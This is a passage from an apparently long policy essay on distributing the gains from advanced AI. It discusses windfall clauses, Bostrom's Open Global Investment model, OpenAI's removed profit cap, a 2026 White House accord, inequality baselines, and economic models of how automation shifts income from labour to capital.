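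States have tried to agree on how to divide a prize before anyone could claim it. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and created an authority to share the proceeds, when nobody was yet mining them commercially. The United States, which had some of the best mining technology, refused to sign. A 1994 agreement dropped the terms that rich countries disliked most, including compulsory transfers of technology, but the United States still has not ratified the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for companies to mine the international seabed under American law. Most countries joined the convention, so such agreements are possible, but they are much less useful if the likely winner stays out.

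One alternative is to avoid having a separate winner. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Members would share control from the start instead of waiting for a winner to hand some over. But the country that hosted the computers could still seize them, and those now in the lead would have to give up their advantage to join.

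### The windfall clause

Companies can make commitments without waiting for a treaty. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain them. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to people harmed by the technology. The donation rate would rise in steps, like an income tax, as a company's profits grew as a share of world output.

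Their worked example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profit in this band | Amount owed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
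| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away just under 10% of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that is about $49 each a year, which would be welcome in the poorest countries but would not replace anyone's wages. The payments become generous only if a single company dominates the world economy. A company with profits equal to half of world output would owe about $58 trillion, or more than $5,800 a person.

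The amount owed under the schedule also depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. A single company with profits equal to 10% of world output would owe 18% of them. Ten companies with profits equal to 1% each would together owe only 0.9% of their combined profit. This makes sense if the main worry is one overwhelmingly rich company, but much less sense if the worry is that income will move from workers to shareholders in general.

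O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing early is cheap because the windfall is unlikely. They estimate that a company with a 1% chance of reaching the profits in the example, and then owing $488 billion a year forever, faces an expected cost today of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They describe their discount rate as approximately 10%. A rate of exactly 10% gives about $980 million, but either sum is modest for a large technology company.

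The same reasoning supports the paper's claim that the clause is legal. American courts usually defer to directors' judgment about donations, and they assess a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. In 2005 Facebook, which had been valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Facebook could not have justified paying him that sum in 2005, but the options were reasonable when it granted them.

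The clause binds only companies that sign it. Courts could enforce it as a contract if it names someone with the right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. For example, a company could lower its reported profit by selling cheaply to an affiliate that never signed. They say careful drafting would solve only part of this problem, and they admit that a clause probably cannot stop a company that deliberately ignores the law.

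Many people would rather tax the windfall and let elected governments spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that this might be better overall, but a clause needs the consent of only a few companies and can send money across borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a compromise, in case taxes cannot capture enough of a monopolist's profits. A clause could also work alongside taxes by excusing a company whose combined tax and donations passed some limit.

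High rates might discourage investment. A project that returns 20% a year before tax returns 15% after a 25% corporate tax, and 7.5% if half of the remainder is owed under the clause. That may be less than it costs to raise the money, and investors could move to companies that had not signed. This objection applies most to the 50% rate, which is charged only on profits above a tenth of world output.

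*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the more troubling objection that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies. Companies pay dividends to many shareholders, but whoever directs a donation of hundreds of billions of dollars gains enormous influence. Managers who expected to control the donations might therefore race harder, even though the clause should weaken the incentive to race by making the prize smaller. Having an independent body distribute the money would largely answer this objection. O'Keefe and colleagues want distribution to be accountable and legitimate, but they leave its design to later work, along with the need to keep developers comfortable enough to sign.

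### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes spreading the gains by selling shares before the winner is known. One or more companies would develop AGI under government safety rules, and people, funds and governments around the world could invest. Even rival states could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Government stakes would be a form of public ownership, which has its own difficulties.

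A company can allocate votes separately from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand, but each earns the same profit. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while Class B and C shares could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

Shares would solve part of the commitment problem. If each of the five actors in the earlier example sold four-fifths of its own venture and bought a fifth of each rival's, every actor would have a claim to 20 units whoever won. The winner would not have to hand over anything it had owned outright. But the shareholders would still need a government that respected their claims.

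The proposal therefore has to bind the host government as well as the company. In the American version, the US government would commit not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom would like these commitments in laws and treaties but would settle for informal pledges. American courts would be the main enforcers. If the United States broke its word, other countries could seize data centres on their own territory. Bostrom also suggests technology that would let a group of parties jointly disable critical hardware. Wide ownership would help too, because powerful Americans who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

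Bostrom acknowledges that an AI company would still be a tempting target, because it might earn vast profits while employing few people, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment. A promise not to impose confiscatory taxes could conflict with the need to support people who had lost their wages. Bostrom expects ordinary taxes to continue and to spread the gains further, but does not say what separates an ordinary tax from a confiscatory one.

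Another problem is that shares go to people who can afford them. Bostrom replies by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to about 1, when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. For an American national project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nationalisation would be fairer to the world, but it doesn't help people without savings, who get nothing under either arrangement unless a government or charity invests for them. Shares limit permutation because people buy them with wealth they already have, but they do much less to prevent concentration.

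Bostrom also concedes that China would probably run its own project even if it owned American shares. He expects investment to make rivals somewhat less desperate, and the effect might be larger if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous. In a preamble to a later version, he says he does not hold the model with great conviction and calls it "basically the status quo". Being close to the status quo makes the proposal easy to adopt, but it also means much of its value lies in discouraging governments from doing something worse.

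### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI once had a commitment much like a windfall clause. It began as a charity in 2015, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. Any returns above these limits would go to the charity.

As OpenAI grew, it needed far more capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion round led by SoftBank in 2025 would have shrunk if the company had not restructured by the end of that year. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

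OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and removed the cap. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

With this change, the charity gained in moderately successful outcomes but gave up most of the money it would have received in the extreme outcome for which OpenAI had designed the cap. Suppose the old caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $500 billion, investors could have claimed all of it under the old rules, while a 26% stake would give the charity $130 billion. If the company were worth $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, but its stake would be worth only $2.6 trillion, before counting the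 warrant or any later dilution.

OpenAI dropped its promise to cap investors' returns while the race was still on, because it needed money from investors who wanted the cap removed, whereas in the usual version of the commitment problem the winner breaks its promise after the race. The change was lawful. The charity's board, which also governed the company, agreed to it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged it in court, but they negotiated conditions and let it go ahead. The people around the world whom the charity exists to benefit had no vote and no right to sue. Investors would put the same pressure on a windfall clause, which would be more likely to survive if changing it required the consent of an independent recipient.

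### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document about the safety of advanced AI. It describes four layers of oversight, under which each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process.

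The summaries in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* and Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* list no provision on profits, taxes, dividends or ownership. The risks they mention are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The accord therefore appears to do nothing to share the gains from AI, although six companies that might earn them took part.

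Even the accord's safety commitments are weak. Trump called them "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that the accord creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies objects that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording that makes a breach impossible to prove. They use "will" only when agreeing to meet regularly and develop standards. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

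Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable, calling the framework "in many ways a positive step" but one that leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might be able to enforce some public promises. This would work best for specific promises, such as a commitment to hire an outside auditor by a certain date. A promise to share profits could be equally specific, and auditors already check profits every year, but the companies would first have to agree on a threshold, a rate and a recipient.

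## Measuring concentration against the current social contract

Clause (ii) of continuity sets no number, unlike a windfall clause, which states the threshold above which a company owes money. Applying clause (ii) therefore requires a way to measure concentration and permutation, and a level to compare them with.

### Five people and twenty units of wealth

Suppose five people, A to E, own 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of wealth. The Gini coefficient is the sum of the wealth gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times their total wealth. The ten gaps here add up to 40, and 5 × 20 is 100, so the coefficient is 0.40.

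Permutation needs a different measure. A rank correlation compares each person's place in the order before and after a change. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place, −1 if the order reverses, and around 0 if people's old places are unrelated to their new ones.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Gini | Rank correlation with today | Wealth that changes hands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
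| Today | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 1 | 0% |
| Concentration | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 18 | 0.72 | 1 | 40% |
| Reversal | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.40 | −1 | 55% |
| D and E swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 30% |
| A and B swap | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 5% |

In the second row, E takes four-fifths of what everyone else owns, and in the third row the order reverses. Either measure alone would show no change in one of these two rows.

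The last two rows show a weakness of rank correlation. It is the same whether the two richest people swap places or the two poorest do, although the first swap moves six times as much wealth. The final column corrects for this and shows that the reversal moves more wealth than the concentration does.

With five people, the Gini coefficient reaches its maximum of 0.8 when one of them owns everything. Bostrom and colleagues give the limit of permutation as zero correlation between present and future rank, "or even an anticorrelation". If the order is going to reverse, E knows in advance that she will lose and can fight the change, whereas with zero correlation nobody knows where they will end up.

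### Lotteries and exchanges of place

Permutation can also be more or less favourable to people who start out poor. Bostrom and colleagues contrast a lottery with a random exchange of places. In the lottery, people hold tickets in proportion to their wealth, so everyone's expected wealth equals what they own now. In the exchange, each person draws a name from an urn containing everyone's names and takes over what that person had.

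Suppose the five people each stake half their wealth on one draw, with a ticket for every unit they own. A keeps 0.5 and has a 5% chance of winning the pot of 10, so her expected wealth is still 1. E keeps 5 and has a 50% chance of winning, so hers is still 10. With the logarithmic utility used earlier for the race between five actors, A values her new position at 0.58 units and E values hers at 8.7. Both would rather not play, but A loses 42% of the value of her wealth and E 13%. Only people who enjoy risk or have a use for unlimited money would favour such a lottery.

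The lottery also makes wealth more concentrated. If E sometimes loses, she can average 10 only by sometimes ending up with more than 10. In this draw the Gini coefficient rises to between 0.45 and 0.60, whoever wins. Any proportional lottery that can change the order of the players raises inequality on average, so clause (ii) counts against it twice.

In a random exchange, everyone's expected wealth is 4. With the same utility function, a draw from the urn is worth about as much as a guaranteed 3 units. A and B would want the exchange, C would be almost indifferent, and D and E would oppose it. But A would do better from an equal division, which gives her 4 without the risk. A random exchange is therefore a poor way to help her, even before counting the damage the upheaval would do.

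A transition to superintelligence could resemble both the lottery and the exchange of places. A boom in share prices works roughly like the lottery, because people with more shares have more tickets. When machines take over a well-paid profession, the result is closer to an exchange of places, because a lawyer's high salary today doesn't protect her rank.

### How far diversification helps

People can hedge against the lottery by diversifying. If all five pool their tickets and share the pot in proportion to their stakes, each gets back exactly what they put in. An index fund does something similar for investors in listed companies. But an index fund offers no protection against a random exchange, because people give up everything they own, including their index funds.

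Even if chance decides which companies succeed, diversification only partly protects an investor's share of wealth when some companies' shares are not for sale. Suppose listed companies make up 90% of all wealth and private AI companies the other 10%. An investor owns 1% of every listed company, or 0.9% of all wealth. If the listed companies double in value and the private ones become worth 20 times as much, the investor's portfolio doubles too, but its share of all wealth falls to 0.47%.

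Firms and countries have less room to diversify than investors. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a country may depend so heavily on one industry that it cannot hedge or change course in time. They add that military power could be reshuffled in the same way. A state might not be able to protect itself by buying many kinds of weapons, or by using its present strength to bargain for a settlement that preserves its rank.

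Most households have almost nothing to diversify. According to wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich*, a German report on American data, the richest 0.1% of US households held $16.15 trillion in shares and funds in the second quarter of 2026, while the poorer half held about $370 billion. That averages about $118 million per household at the top and $5,400 per household in the poorer half. Most people's main asset is their ability to earn a wage, and nobody can exchange part of a future career for shares.

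### Three possible baselines

Measuring concentration against the current social contract requires a baseline figure. At least three could serve: today's inequality before taxes, the inequality left after taxes and transfers, or the level of inequality that citizens accept as fair.

Inequality before taxes is the simplest measure, but it varies greatly between countries. The world figures below come from the *Executive Summary* of the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*. The figures for India are from the same report, as cited by The Wire, an Indian news site. The Swedish figures are approximate and come from the Lab's earlier estimates.

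| | Income share of top 10% | Income share of bottom 50% | Wealth share of top 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World | over 50% | under 10% | 75% |
| India | 58% | 15% | 65% |
| Sweden | about 30% | about 25% | about 60% |

In India the average person in the top tenth earns about 19 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. In Sweden the ratio is about 6. If AI brought the top tenth's share of income to 50% in both countries, inequality would fall in India and rise by two-thirds in Sweden, relative to each country's current level. A ceiling based on wealth would be almost the same in the two countries, because Sweden has some very large fortunes despite its fairly equal incomes.

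The limit depends on the baseline's date as well as its country. The top 1% of Americans received about a tenth of national income before tax in 1980 and receive about a fifth today, according to the World Inequality Lab's earlier work. A rule that let this share rise by a third would have capped it at about 13% in 1980 but would cap it at about 27% now. If officials updated the baseline every year, a slow rise might never break the rule, because each increase would raise the baseline for the next year. The baseline therefore needs a fixed date, and choosing that date means deciding how much of the past increase to accept.

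The size of that past increase is also disputed. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter use the same kind of tax records but find a smaller rise in top shares before taxes and little change after taxes. Much of the disagreement is over how to assign income that never appears on a tax return.

Inequality after taxes and transfers fits the idea of a social contract better, since taxes and benefits make up much of that contract. The World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and transfers reduce income gaps by more than 30% both in Europe and in North America and Oceania. On OECD figures, France and the United States both have Gini coefficients of about 0.5 before taxes and transfers, but afterwards France's is about 0.3 and America's about 0.4. In the study of household incomes from 2005 to 2014 that Shafik cites, British transfers fully offset the fall in market incomes.

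This baseline allows inequality before tax to grow without limit as long as the state keeps redistributing more. Suppose the top tenth receives 45% of national income before tax and 35% after, so the state moves 10% of national income away from them. If AI raised their share before tax to 80%, the state would have to move 45% of national income every year to bring it back to 35%. Official statistics would show no change in inequality after tax, but everyone else would depend far more on the top tenth's willingness to keep paying.

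After-tax income is also a poor measure for the very richest, because a rise in the value of a founder's shares isn't taxable income until the founder sells. The World Inequality Lab reports that effective income tax rates climb for most of the population but fall sharply for people with fortunes above $100 million.

The level that citizens accept as fair is very hard to measure, though it sounds the most democratic of the three. In 2005, Michael Norton and Dan Ariely asked Americans what share of the country's wealth the richest fifth owned, and what share it should own. The average guess was 59% and the average ideal was 32%, while the true figure was about 84%. Later researchers got quite different answers by asking about average household wealth instead of percentages. If the original answers are roughly right, Americans have not knowingly accepted today's distribution. A baseline of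 32% would require an enormous redistribution before superintelligence arrived, which is hard to describe as continuity.

Inequality after taxes and transfers, measured at a fixed date before the transition, is probably the best baseline for living standards. It should be paired with a measure of who owns wealth before tax, because ownership gives people control that annual taxes do not remove.

### The latest figures

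Wealth is more concentrated than income almost everywhere. The World Inequality Lab reports that the poorer half of humanity owns 2% of the world's wealth, while the richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much. The share of world wealth held by the richest 0.001% has grown from almost 4% in 1995 to over 6% today.

The Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates of how US household wealth is distributed begin in 1989. The top 1% held 30.8% in the third quarter of 2024 and 31.7% a year later, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Their share has since reached 32.5%, the highest on record, compared with 2.3% for the bottom half, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) called the earlier 31.7% share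 the highest since the Second World War, but the Fed's series starts too late to support that comparison without other data.

The gap is also widening among the rich. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* that the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68%. The top 0.1%, about 137,000 households, have an average of more than $200 million each, compared with about $63,000 for households in the bottom half.

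Even so, the trend for the bottom half depends on the starting date. *Már nem elég tehetősnek lenni Amerikában* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, notes that the bottom half's wealth has grown faster in percentage terms than the top 0.1%'s since 2019, mainly because of house prices and pandemic support. Since the end of the Biden administration, the bottom half has done worse than average. Fakti's *Wealth boom meets price shock in US* puts growth at 16.5% for all households and about 10% for the bottom half.

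These figures are less exact than their decimal places suggest. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed surveys households in detail only every three years and forecasts who owns what in the quarters since the last survey. The latest survey results behind the 2026 coverage are from 2022, before most of the AI boom. The Fed knows quite well how much share prices have risen since then, but it has to estimate who holds the shares now.

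The World Inequality Database has a different limitation. Our World in Data (2026) describes the database's method as a combination of surveys and wealth inferred from the income on tax returns. A stake in a young AI company may pay no income, so the tax-based part of the method could easily miss it.

### AI fortunes on paper and in cash

Much of the recent growth in the wealth of the richest people comes from a stock market that AI has helped to push up. The top 0.1% of American households have gained $14.5 trillion since the end of 2019, about $10 trillion of it from shares and funds. The number of people worldwide who own at least $30 million rose 14.4% in the past year to 556,850, and together they hold $63.8 trillion. Világgazdaság links the growing concentration of wealth to markets driven by AI.

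AI's contribution to any one fortune is hard to estimate. Early in 2026, CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* put Elon Musk's wealth at $668 billion, about 2% of America's annual output. Musk owns an AI company, and investors value his car company partly for its work on self-driving and robots, but his fortune also includes a rocket company. The link to AI is clearer for Jensen Huang, who owns roughly 3.5% of the chip maker Nvidia and gains about $35 billion for each $1 trillion added to its market value.

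Nearly all of this is market value rather than cash. The St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) shows that holdings fell from $13.7 trillion to $13.3 trillion in the first quarter of 2026. By the end of the second quarter they had reached the $16.15 trillion mentioned above. Megaw's *Oregon’s Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (2026) reports that US household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter, with shares accounting for $10.7 trillion of the rise. The total increase was larger than the country's economic output in a quarter.

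Valuations of private companies are even less certain. Suppose investors pay $10 billion for 2% of an AI company. That values the company at $500 billion on paper, and a founder with 5% of it has $25 billion. If she tried to sell everything, she would reveal that she wanted to get out, and buyers might demand a 30% discount, which would leave $17.5 billion. Federal tax at 23.8% would reduce that to about $13.3 billion.

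A stock market crash would make the distribution of wealth look more equal without helping anyone. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. If share prices halved, average household wealth would fall from about $204 million to $145 million in the top 0.1%, and from $63,000 to about $60,000 in the bottom half. The ratio between them would drop from more than 3,200 to about 2,400.

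Paper wealth still matters. Owners can borrow against their shares without selling them, and a founder with special voting shares controls a company just as firmly after its share price has halved. Realised income matters more for living standards, but the votes attached to shares may matter more for power than either their price or the income they produce.

### Ten times richer and a thousand times richer

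Suppose that AI makes A, B, C and D ten times richer and E a thousand times richer, so that they now own 10, 20, 30, 40 and 10,000 units. Nobody has become poorer or changed rank, but the Gini coefficient has risen from 0.40 to 0.79, almost the highest possible for five people, and E's share of all wealth has risen from 50% to 99%.

A relative limit, such as a ceiling on the Gini coefficient or on E's share, rules this out. An absolute limit could be either a minimum that nobody may fall below, which this outcome easily meets, or a maximum gap in units of wealth, which it exceeds. But a maximum gap would also rule out growth that makes all five people exactly ten times richer, because the gap between A and E would grow from 9 to 90. The United States since 2019 is a milder real case. The bottom half gained faster than the top 0.1% in percentage terms, while the gap in average household wealth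 between them grew by more than $100 million. A maximum gap is therefore a bad test for any period of fast growth.

The choice between a minimum and a relative limit depends partly on what people want to buy. Machines can make more clothes, medicines and films, so A may have ten times as many of those, but machines cannot make more land beside a particular lake. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on land, its price rises in proportion to total wealth, which grows 505-fold, from 20 units to 10,100. A then has ten times as much to spend but can buy only about 2% as much land as before.

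Political influence is scarce in the same way, because one candidate's victory is another's defeat. The World Inequality Lab notes that the richest tenth of citizens already provide most political donations in France and South Korea. With E a thousand times richer, the other four could each donate ten times as much and still lose most of their influence. A guaranteed minimum can protect people's consumption of things that machines can mass-produce, but protecting their access to land and their political voice requires a relative limit.

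We can't tell from either limit whether E's fortune is unnecessary, or whether it would be unfair if everyone else had enough. To judge whether it is unnecessary, we have to compare it with other feasible outcomes. Suppose a different policy would make A to D nine times richer and E twenty times richer. E's share of all wealth would rise to 69% instead of 99%. Compared with the first policy, A would have a tenth less to spend on machine-made goods but could buy about 30 times as much land.

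## How automation could shift income from workers to owners

A fall in labour's share of national income can concentrate income even if each person's share of total wages and total capital income stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the richest tenth of a country receives 35% of all wages and 70% of all capital income. If labour earns 60% of national income and capital earns 40%, this group gets 21% of national income from wages and 28% from capital, or 49% altogether. If labour's share falls to 10%, the group's total rises to 66.5%.

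In this example, the group can't receive more than 70%, even if labour earns nothing, unless ownership becomes more concentrated or the new income goes to assets that rich people already hold. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster, gives figures in which the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of the listed shares that households hold. If all capital income were divided like those shares and labour earned 10% of national income, the richest tenth would receive 87% of the total.

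### The elasticity of substitution

As an economy accumulates machines, capital's share of income may rise or fall, depending on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machinery and firms respond by using 2% more machinery per worker, σ is 2. If they use 0.5% more, σ is 0.5.

A common formula for output *Y*, given capital *K* and labour *L*, is

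*Y* = [*aK*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*r*</sup>]<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the importance of capital. If firms pay for each worker and each machine according to what it adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)] × (*K* ÷ *L*)<sup>*r*</sup>.

When σ is above 1, *r* is positive, so as capital accumulates, the ratio grows without limit and capital's share approaches 1. When σ is below 1, *r* is negative and capital's share shrinks towards zero. When σ is exactly 1, the shares stay constant.

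In the table below, capital starts with 40% of income and the number of workers never changes. Wages are multiples of their starting level.

| σ | Capital share with 10 times the capital | Wage | Capital share with 100 times the capital | Wage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 6% | 2.4 | 0.7% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 | 40% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 68% | 1.9 | 87% | 4.6 |

Trammell and Patel explain the first row by comparing capital to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a great deal. If they all dig more until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls so much that they earn less in total. With σ above 1, the price of capital falls more slowly than its quantity grows, so its owners earn more.

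Wages rise in every row, including the one where labour's share collapses. With a hundred times the capital, workers even earn more when σ is 2 than when it is 0.5. A falling labour share therefore worsens inequality but need not make workers poorer. Wages fall when technology changes the formula by letting machines do work that only people could do before.

### Estimates from an economy that still needs workers

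Most estimates of σ are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Studies of individual firms and industries have reached similar conclusions. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty assumed that σ was above 1, which led many economists to reject his account of the past.

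But all these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people to build, run or repair them. Even goods from highly automated factories contain a lot of labour if we count the whole supply chain. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, Trammell said that capital's share of the value of American computers and electronics is only about 50% on this measure, and has been stable. An estimate of how readily firms replaced lathe operators with lathes is weak evidence of how readily they would replace workers with machines that could also design, build and repair the lathes.

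The same lack of data makes it hard to show that σ will rise above 1. Trammell and Patel predict that it will, based on what they expect machines to be able to do. Nobody has measured σ in a fully automated industry, because none exists.

### Three models of machines that replace workers

Models of highly automated economies give very different results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) surveys them and calls their growth paths "radically assumption-sensitive".

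Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), consider machines that are perfect substitutes for workers. In a simple version, output is the square root of the product of capital and labour. An economy with 100 units of capital and 100 workers produces 100 units, and each worker earns 0.5. Adding 300 machines that each do one person's job doubles output to 200 but halves the wage to 0.25, because labour has become more plentiful relative to capital. Human workers' share of output falls from 50% to 12.5%.

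High returns then encourage investors to build more of the other capital, such as factories and vehicles. Once that has also quadrupled, output reaches 400 and the wage returns to 0.5, but workers' share of output is still 12.5%. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this recovery fails if production needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. If land accounts for a tenth of output in the example, the wage ends up about 13% lower than it started, and landowners gain.

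In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages might change on the way to such machines. They divide work into tasks of varying complexity and assume that machines master the simple ones first. Wages then depend on two opposing forces: automation, which crowds workers into fewer tasks, and the accumulation of capital, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Wages could therefore rise for a long time and still collapse later.

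In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the long run, assuming that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power (compute) and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Some work, which he calls bottleneck work, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are producing energy and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, which he suggests may include crafts, hospitality and even academic economics. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep up with a growing economy, but people may still do some supplementary work entirely by themselves.

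If all work is bottleneck work, output in Restrepo's model becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the total supply of compute, *H* is the compute it would take to reproduce everything people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Each person earns *A* times the compute needed to reproduce the most demanding work that he or she can do. The upper limit on wages in the earlier example of the server racks has become the wage itself. Labour's share is *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), so if *H* is 1 and *Q* grows from 1 to 99, the share falls from 50% to 1% while wages stay the same.

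The shift could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and that of a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. On these figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. Computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and has grown about a thousandfold again since. This suggests that labour could keep a large share of income for years after machines learn to do everything. The figures don't predict a date, because estimates for the brain are very rough and a machine may need much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

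Fortune (2026) described Restrepo's paper as arguing that most people's work isn't important enough to be worth replacing. The paper does raise this possibility, but in its model, the pay of people who keep these supplementary jobs cannot keep up with a growing economy. Their work isn't automated because they earn less than it would cost to have a machine do it.

Restrepo nevertheless expects wages to be higher on average than before such machines existed. In his model, people could always ignore the machines and go on producing for each other, so trading with the machines' owners can only help them as a group. But people can produce for each other only if they still have land, energy and materials, and the model has no separate market for land. If machine owners could outbid workers for these resources, wages might fall, as in the land example above. The models' results therefore differ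 on living standards, but in each model labour's share of income shrinks towards zero if machines can do all work and keep multiplying.

### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell and Patel combine this result with Piketty's account of how fortunes grow. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy with full automation. By this they mean one in which capital is abundant and machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. Their argument has five steps:

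1. Until now, labour and capital have needed each other. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. When rich people accumulated capital, they drove down the return on it and raised wages, which limited the growth of inequality.
2. Full automation ends this correction. Robots can operate and build other robots, so new capital no longer has to wait for workers, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.
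3. Income then becomes at least as unequal as wealth. It is probably more unequal, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to an automated economy.
4. The gap keeps widening, because rich people tend to save more of their income and earn higher returns.
5. Nobody can work their way up any more. Almost everything eventually belongs to people who were among the richest at the transition and who saved the most, or to their heirs.

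They conclude that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

For the third step, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure they know of is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The fourth step requires only small differences in behaviour. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. One family starts with 100 units and saves 90% of its income, and another starts with 1 unit and saves half. After 30 years the poorer family has 17 times what it started with, but the richer family has more than 800 times as much as the poorer one, up from 100 times. If the richer family earned 25% by investing in private companies closed to others, the ratio would be about 2,500. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital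 in 2000 and hold 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel.

In the terms of clause (ii), this future has extreme concentration and very little permutation after the transition. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants to catch up to take large risks before it, though they admit that most who try will go bankrupt.

### How high the capital share could go

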